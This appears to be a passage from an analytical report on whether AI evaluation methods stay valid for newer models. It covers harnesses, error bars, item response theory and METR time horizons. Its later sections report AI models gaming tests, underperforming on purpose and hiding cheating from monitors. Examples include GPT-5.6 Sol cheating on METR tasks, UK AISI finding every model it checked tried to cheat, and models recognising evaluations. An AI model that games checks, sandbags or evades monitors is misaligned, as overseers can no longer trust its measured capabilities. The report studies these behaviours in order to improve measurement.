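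OpenAI had already found the cause on the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of its staff explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

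OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's runs on Astra five weeks later showed a similar effect. Anyone who had applied the July lesson unchanged to the September model would have correctly predicted a large gain, which supports premise 2. However, this evidence covers only one lesson, from one company's models on one test, over a very short period. The lesson also probably depends on OpenAI training its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it could no longer hold if that training changed.

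### Harness comparisons on other tests

METR found much smaller differences. Most of its time-horizon measurements use one of two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. Critics suspected that commercial harnesses would do far better, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this on two models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is close to chance, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5 percent.

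METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max either. It had developed Triframe for o1-preview, a 2024 model, and in preliminary results GPT-5 still performed better with Triframe than with ReAct. So a harness can stay useful for models newer than the one it was built for. However, these comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and METR suspects that small changes to its version of Claude Code would improve the results.

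A harness that helps on one test may not help on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, a commercial harness. On METR's tasks, Claude Code showed no advantage with the same model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise concludes that how much the harness matters depends on the benchmark.

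The harness had very little effect on success in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tried three open-weight models with three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variance in success, and the model explained 2.7 percent. Since the variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.25, a harness typically moved the success rate by less than 3 percentage points from the average. However, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per solved task with one harness as with another.

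These results may mean that harnesses matter most when they withhold something the model needs, as the standard ARC harness withholds the model's earlier reasoning. Once a harness supplies what the model needs, further refinement may add little. Nobody has tested this directly.

Harness effects might shrink as models improve, because a stronger model can work around a poor tool. Figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are consistent with this. On SWE-bench coding tasks, GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. But these numbers come from different teams, the Claude range combines two models, and scores near the top of a test have less room to vary.

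Starace wrote down beforehand that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the prediction failed when he tested it. He ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The prediction held for Anthropic's models on the 53 easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the 86 harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so the strongest of the three had the largest gap. Opus 4.7 answered 84 percent of these correctly with the best harness and 56 percent with the worst.

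Those figures leave out runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions falls from 28 to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than the design. Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, which is not how most people would use them. Even so, his data give testers no reason to assume that better models will make careful elicitation unnecessary.

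His results for other companies' models give reason to doubt that one harness will work well for every model. A design with a planner, an actor and a rater clearly beat the simple loop for all three Anthropic models on the harder questions, but its advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Many harness comparisons are too small to support such conclusions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15. When the researchers reran one combination of model and harness without changing anything, the score rose from 73 to 87 percent.

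### Recovering hidden abilities by fine-tuning

Testers normally can't tell how close they have come to a model's best performance, because they don't know what the best is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by deliberately hiding models' abilities. They trained small models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password, and could compare the result with the model's performance with the password.

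Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also restored performance on others. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could still recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers often recovered most of the ability.

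These small numbers help answer a common objection to fine-tuning, that it might teach a model a new ability rather than reveal one it already has. One demonstration can't teach a model to program. If a handful of examples greatly improves performance, the model almost certainly had the ability already.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them closely, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. This is a serious limitation for dangerous abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good demonstrations of them.

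The technique has held up well so far. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging a rival method that works on a model's internal activity. That paper's tests include password-locked versions of eleven models and some harder cases, such as models that learned through trial and error to do badly when shown a certain cue.

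Two years of success is better evidence of transfer than there is for any prompt. But researchers built all of these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform deliberately during ordinary training might hide its abilities differently.

### Whether the procedure outlasts the prompts

Some prompts and harnesses stop helping, or start to hurt performance, when the model changes. Testers can try several of each on every new model, measure the gain from each, and report how much effort they spent searching. This procedure isn't specific to any model, so it is more likely to last than any one prompt or harness.

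There is some evidence that it does. Since April 2025, METR has made the same comparison between its own harnesses and commercial ones on five models, and each time it learned whether its usual results were much too low. Starace points out that running even one alternative harness will show whether a score depends heavily on the first, and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did that for Astra.

Even the best result is only a lower bound, however. To find out how far it falls short, testers could fix a list of techniques and a budget, estimate each new model's best performance at release, and compare that estimate a year later with the best anyone had since achieved with the same model. If the shortfall stayed about the same from one generation to the next, they could add a safety margin of that size to future results. If it grew, premise 2 would be false for elicitation in the sense that matters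 most for safety. Password-locked versions of successive models would allow a quicker trial, since the experimenters would already know what each model can do. None of the studies here has applied a fixed procedure across generations with either method.

Poor reporting makes it hard to reconstruct such a record from existing work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4 percent of those with full text available reported when the evaluation took place. Without the date, a reader often can't tell which model version the researchers tested or which techniques were available to them, let alone how many hours they spent looking for a better prompt.

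## Statistical methods tested on newer models

Statistics offers better evidence on premise 2 than elicitation does. Some statistical results are mathematically proven to hold for any test-taker, and researchers have tested others on models stronger or newer than those used to develop the method.

### Error bars

The usual formula for the standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of questions drawn at random from a large pool and s is the share of the whole pool that the model would answer correctly. Each question scores 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its result (the average squared distance from s) is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers has variance ns(1 − s). Dividing that number by n gives the score and divides the variance by n², leaving s(1 − s)/n. The standard error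 is the square root of this variance.

For a model that scores 90 percent on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.09/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.2 points either way, and the resulting range contains the true value in about 95 percent of such tests.

The proof doesn't depend on who or what answers the questions, so it will hold for the models of 2030 as it does for schoolchildren. This makes it the clearest support for premise 2. But the formula is already in statistics textbooks, and most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed left such statistics out, so the field seems to lack people to apply the formula, not people to improve it.

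Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same questions. In the earlier example, one model scores 90 percent on a 400-question test and another scores 86. The simple formula, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, gives the 4-point gap a standard error of 2.3 points, too large for statistical significance. If the models answered the same questions, testers can instead score each question +1 if only the first model got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. Suppose the first model alone solved 26 questions and the second alone solved 10. The 400 scores then have a variance of 0.09 − 0.04², or 0.0884, and their average has a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap is now 2.7 standard errors wide, which is significant. This method only requires testers to keep a record of the individual answers.

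Grouped questions have the opposite effect. A reading test might ask ten questions about each of 20 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of the questions about it. If answers about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 200 questions are then as informative as 54 independent ones, and an error bar from the simple formula is about half as wide as it should be.

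The rule of 1.96 standard errors fails when a test has few tasks or the score is near the ceiling. It assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which holds for averages of many results but not for ten results close to a boundary. If a model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the rule gives a range of 71 to 109 percent. If it succeeds in all 10, the rule gives a standard error of zero, as if perfect reliability were certain, even though a model with a true success rate of 75 percent would get the same result about once in every 18 tests. An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 handles such cases much better. For 9 successes in 10, it runs from about 60 to 98 percent.

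Small samples are becoming more common as testers move from exam questions to long, expensive tasks. UK AISI's results on its simulated corporate network, for example, came from ten attempts per model. Testers who apply the usual procedure for thousand-question benchmarks to such tests will be too confident in some of the most important results, but a remedy has existed for nearly a century.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

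The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST report, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of a similar kind.

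Suppose a model always answers 160 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly and gets each of the other 38 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 179/198, or 90.4 percent. Only the 38 uncertain questions can vary between runs, so one run estimates this accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points, and ten runs reduce the error to 0.5. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points after one run. More runs can reduce that only to 1.4 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions and would shrink only if new ones were added.

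The report applies the distinction to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival on a test without having good evidence that it would win on a fresh set of similar questions. A government that wants to know whether a model can do dangerous work nearly always needs the generalized figure, so it has to accept the wider margin of error.

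Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, an established technique that few AI evaluators use. It analyses every model's answers together and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but it requires more assumptions. It also revealed differences that were not visible in the averages. Models scored about 83 percent both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but the table problems varied more in difficulty, and models answered them more consistently when a question was repeated.

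The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to GPQA's own difficulty labels. Expert opinion is therefore a poor guide to which questions are hard for models, and testers need data from models. But difficulties estimated from the answers of 22 models may be wrong for later models.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works in a similar way. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

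P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 98 percent if it is four units above. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

Testers learn the most about a model's ability from questions it has an even chance of answering correctly. Statisticians measure this as information, which in the Rasch model is P(1 − P) for each question, where P is the probability of a correct answer. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When ability equals difficulty, each question contributes 0.25. When ability is four units higher, P is 0.982 and each question contributes only about 0.018, so testers need about 14 times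 as many questions for the same precision. A standard error of 0.3 units requires about 45 questions at the model's own level or about 630 questions four units below it.

Making a saturated test longer could keep it working in theory, but errors in the answer key prevent this in practice. A model whose ability is four units above the difficulty of the questions misses only 1.8 percent of the sound ones. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU contain errors. On such a test, a strong model would lose marks mostly on the faulty questions, and adding thousands more questions of the same quality would not help.

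Item response theory can help find mislabelled benchmark questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Their version estimates four values for each question: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, the chance of a lucky guess, and a ceiling on how often even the strongest model would match the answer key. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions by this measure, 95 percent were mislabelled.

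The referee for that figure was GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake they all shared would have gone unnoticed. Anyone with a table of models' answers can repeat the procedure on a new benchmark at little cost, which makes it one of the more useful methods for a field that keeps replacing its tests. However, the models must disagree on some questions, because a question they all answer alike provides no information about which is stronger. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer.

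A shortage of test-takers limits how precisely such a scale can be calibrated. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AI researchers have only tens or hundreds of models, far fewer than the large samples of people in human testing, and that asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't create new test-takers. Even if 100 models were all at exactly the right level for a question, the standard error of its difficulty would be 0.2 units. The error is larger for very hard questions, because only the few strongest models provide much information about them. With eight such models, the standard error is 0.7 units, so a question that looks one unit harder than another may not be harder. The scale is therefore least precise at the top, which is the part needed to measure the next generation of models.

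### Linking old tests to new ones

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers set the zero by convention, for example at the average ability of their models. If they analyse two tests separately, a 3 on one scale may mean something different from a 3 on the other. Shared questions or shared test-takers let researchers put both tests on the same scale.

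Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on an old test and gets 27 percent of the questions right on a new, harder test. If the new questions are about equally hard, the Rasch formula puts their difficulty at 2 on the old scale. A later model has saturated the old test but scores 73 percent on the new one, which gives it an ability of 3 on the same scale. The old test could not have measured the later model directly, but it was needed to place the new questions on the scale.

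Saturated benchmarks can therefore still serve as anchors if somebody keeps the old results and runs a few weaker models on each new test. This is a modest point against premise 1, because an expired test keeps part of its value.

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and in its Capabilities Index. Models that have taken several benchmarks connect them, so two models can be placed on one scale without having taken the same test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the scores behind the index reduce to a general level of capability and a remainder that depends on which company made the model. A single number therefore summarises general progress reasonably well, but it hides systematic differences between companies' models and could be a poor guide to a particular dangerous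 ability.

Each link also adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 units, a chain of four independent links has a standard error of 0.4. Leaked questions are a greater danger. If the linking model saw the old test in training, its estimated ability will be too high, which makes the new questions look harder than they are. Every later model that answers them will be rated too high, and later scores on the new test won't reveal the mistake.

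### Predictions for stronger models

The most direct way to test a calibrated scale is to predict the results of models left out of the calibration. Much of the evidence comes from attempts to save money by running only part of a benchmark. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method used complete results from one group of models, plus up to 50 answers from each model in a second group, to estimate the second group's full scores.

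In one experiment, the researchers assigned models to the two groups at random. In another, they developed each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30 percent. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for six of the methods.

| Method, with 50 questions | Models chosen at random | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
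| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions, which learn from past models how a few answers relate to the full score, were the best methods when tested on randomly chosen models but among the worst on stronger models. The relationship they had learned from weaker models did not hold for stronger ones. A user who tested them only on randomly chosen models would not have seen this failure.

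Item response theory degraded much less, but on stronger models both versions were slightly worse than averaging 50 random answers, so the calibration no longer helped. This counts against the hope that question difficulties estimated from old models would let testers measure new models with fewer questions.

The corrected average did best on stronger models and beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the new model's average on the random sample, then uses the old models' answers to predict how the new model would do on every question. These predictions show whether the sampled questions look easier or harder for the new model than the rest. If they look two points easier, the method lowers the estimate by almost two points when the benchmark is large. Bad predictions make the correction less useful but don't push the estimate consistently in one direction, because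 the sample is random. The lesson for premise 2 is that a method transfers better when it relies on fresh data from the new model and uses old data only to refine the result.

But the corrected average reduced the error on stronger models by only 2.3 percent with 200 questions. Asking the stronger models 100 random questions and taking the average gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any of the 11 methods achieved with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample also beats every method among similar models, but their averaged results contradict this. For those models, the best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100.

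This experiment divided models by score rather than release date. The strongest models are often the newest, but a new small model may be weak, and models from the same year may be similar even when their scores differ widely. The experiment shows that many methods fail on stronger models, but it gives only indirect evidence about how they perform on newer ones.

### Predictions for later models

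Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided models by date. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and built a tool called BenchPress to estimate the rest. It starts from the average level of each model and benchmark, then uses two more numbers for each to account for the remaining variation. When they hid scores at random, the tool's estimates had a median error of 4.6 points.

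The researchers then chose 27 models released in 2025, between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they gave BenchPress only the scores of earlier models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median prediction error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures overstate the tool's accuracy, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and BenchPress is given ten of them, ten of the 25 errors are automatically zero, and the reported median is only the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. This hardly matters when one score is revealed, so the 9.2-point figure is the most trustworthy of the three. The choice of period also made prediction easier. Reasoning models already existed when it began, so the experiment did not test predictions across the largest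 recent change in how models work.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also fitted BenchPress to the oldest third of the models and, separately, to the middle third, then used each fit to predict scores for the newest third. The fit to the middle third gave significantly better predictions. The calibration therefore becomes less accurate as new models appear, and maintaining it requires continued funding for new scores. They warn that the two-number pattern describes the current collection of scores and may not last.

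An error of about five points may be acceptable to a developer deciding whether another maths exam is worth running, which is the kind of use BenchPress is intended for. It is too large for a company whose model might be five points above or below a danger threshold. BenchPress also needs existing scores for any benchmark it predicts, and a new test of a dangerous ability has none. The main analysis dropped benchmarks with fewer than eight scores.

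Studies of item response theory more often hold out questions than models. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used the wording of a question to predict how models would answer it. They calibrated their method on a random 80 percent of the questions in 11 types of task and predicted the rest. It worked well within one type of task, but when they calibrated it on one type and applied it to another, its ranking of questions by difficulty for a given model was often close to chance. They also report the 90th percentile of their results, which only the best-predicted tenth of cases exceeds, so typical performance must have been worse. *Beyond Scores* (2026) likewise holds back a random tenth of the questions for the same 41 models. Neither experiment can show whether a calibration stays accurate for a new generation of models.

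Even without newer models, item response theory does not always beat simple averaging. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 18 tasks from HELM. With eight questions per task, averaging had a mean error of 9 points, and the paper's version of item response theory had a mean error of 34. The second error is so large, and fell so little between one question and eight, that it probably reflects a bad fit rather than a flaw in the theory. On the paper's other collection of benchmarks, item response theory beat averaging with one question per task but lost to it with eight.

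### Reading the transcripts of a saturated test

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, comes closest to a full test of premise 2. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy tasks can still indicate its ability when its score on a saturated test no longer does. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to calibrate predictions for the next. They treated a task as saturated if the three best older models all solved it. Using only correct solutions to saturated tasks, their methods predicted each newer model's ability on the harder tasks, as measured by item response theory with fixed difficulties.

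The most successful method had a language model compare two solutions at a time for signs of which solver was more capable. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its typical error was about 0.5 units of ability (mean squared error 0.26), compared with about 1.2 (mean squared error 1.37) for a baseline without access to the solutions. In coding, the method also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even without access to the models' reasoning.

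However, the baseline was very weak. It assumed that AI had made no progress, giving every newer model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Extending the recent trend by six months would have been a fairer comparison, and the advantage would probably have been smaller.

The method also failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In maths, it underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Under the Rasch formula, if such a model would answer a question correctly half the time, the method would have predicted only 5 to 11 percent. It remained accurate on three models from the same period that lacked built-in reasoning. Removing the reasoning text from the solutions roughly halved the squared error but did not fix the problem. Over a longer history of maths and science tests, the method failed to beat the weak baseline in four of ten comparisons.

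This is how premise 2 would fail in practice. The method worked while new models resembled old ones, then produced a large error, in the dangerous direction, when developers changed how models work. A tester in early 2025 could have discovered the error only by running harder tasks. The study's good results in coding and cybersecurity cover only two half-years, and neither included a comparable change.

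### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has lasted longer than most tests because its unit does not come from AI models. METR pays programmers to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

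P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. This is a form of item response theory in which the logarithm of human working time replaces the estimated difficulty. METR can therefore add a new task to the scale by timing people on it, without rerunning old models. The scale now runs from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a more than 20,000-fold range that no fixed exam could cover.

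The scale still needs tasks that are too hard for the model. The hardest tasks in METR's collection take people about 30 hours, according to Lee. With a horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, a model would still complete those tasks 29 percent of the time. METR then has too few failures to tell how much further the curve extends. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. That range represents about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every six or seven months, the rate Lee uses, or 11 months if it doubles every 89 days, the rate *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports for the period since 2024.

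Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the Opus 4.6 result from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. This probably explains why Becker's figure is higher than the 12 hours that Lee gives. The correction is small compared with the width of the interval, but it affected the newest models, which people most want to measure.

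By May 2026, METR had almost no tasks long enough to test the newest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task collection, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. As of early October, METR does not seem to have published a horizon for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, or a new collection with enough long tasks to measure them.

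Longer tasks would also make human working time harder to interpret as a unit. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas projects that take weeks usually involve other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. A model with a horizon of 160 hours on METR's kind of task might still be unable to do a month of ordinary work. NIST's finding that human labels poorly predict difficulty for models is another reason for caution, although METR measures working time rather than opinions, and its tasks vary far more in difficulty than GPQA's.

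METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Ten tasks at each of 40, 80 and 160 hours, with three people on each, would cost at least $420,000 in wages, not including the cost of designing the tasks and checking the results. Lee expects recruiting people to be harder than paying them, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. He thinks tasks of these lengths would keep the measure useful for at least another couple of years. That may be optimistic, because a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in about 11 months if the horizon doubled every 89 days.

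## Models that recognise or game tests

Error bars, item response theory and time horizons all rely on the test-taker attempting the task as set and behaving as it would outside the test. But a capable language model can take a shortcut to a passing score, which makes it look more capable than it is. It can hide what it can do by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also recognise a safety test and behave better than usual. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to detect emissions tests.

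### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with its ReAct harness. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
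|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR says none of these figures is robust. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

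A narrower interval wouldn't show which figure is right, because the interval covers only the error from having a limited number of tasks. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent (50 of 80) if testers drop the 20 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, the standard errors would shrink to about half a point, but the three scores would stay the same.

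The true score is 50 + 20u, where u is the unknown share of the 20 tasks that the model could have solved honestly. Watching the model cheat provides little information about u. Dropping the tasks amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. In METR's case, dropping tasks also left no data for several informative long tasks.

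Testers can estimate u, the share of flagged tasks a model can solve without the shortcut, by removing the shortcut and running those tasks again. Anthropic did this after improved detection flagged 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research. With the leaked solutions blocked, the model still solved 8 of the 11 problems. This gives a u of about 0.73, although the sample is so small that the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.43 to 0.90. The overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, so cheating had hardly affected it. Repeating METR's longest tasks would cost more, but the same procedure should work.

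METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This was reasonable, but a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which is what the test was supposed to detect. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

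### How often models cheat

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. In one case, a setup mistake made a task impossible, and the model's persistent attempts to get around it set off a security alert.

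UK AISI monitored the runs with a language model and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. If a monitor raises no false alarms and catches a share d of real cases, the true rate of cheating is the flagged rate divided by d. For example, if d is two-thirds and the monitor flags 14 percent of runs, the true rate is 21 percent. If the next model cheats just as often but hides it well enough that d falls to one-third, the monitor will flag only 7 percent. Testers who still use the old d will then report a true rate of 10.5 percent and wrongly conclude that cheating has halved.

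Asking models about their behaviour can't replace a good monitor. When UK AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI also has people review the transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, cheating hasn't inflated those results. It warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

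Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 percent probability of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The testing company Gray Swan put the same model at 4.1 percent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. On a third, unfinished benchmark, the figure was about 30 percent. The rankings are more consistent than the rates. Grok and Gemini models cheated much more than Anthropic's in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's testing. Customers can use rankings to help choose a model, but testers can't use them to work out how much to correct a score.

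### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of training to improve their capabilities. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested also rose, from 20 to 80 percent, during its training, according to Anthropic figures cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

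Li and colleagues collected transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. Anthropic's improvement may partly reflect model size, because its lowest score came from Haiku 4.5, a small model.

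A model that notices tests when asked may not notice them otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which they say nobody has tested. The scores therefore depend on models cooperating with the test, and evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt that they do.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine that instead of asking the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model they found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. But each model showed signs of awareness, even weak ones, in at most 6.1 percent of its answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers those would be. Counting a model's remarks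 about being tested is therefore a poor way to find out what it has noticed.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In November 2026, OpenAI's researchers compared six models' performance on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match the test to real cases only approximately. Still, a tester who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have corrected these scores in the wrong direction.

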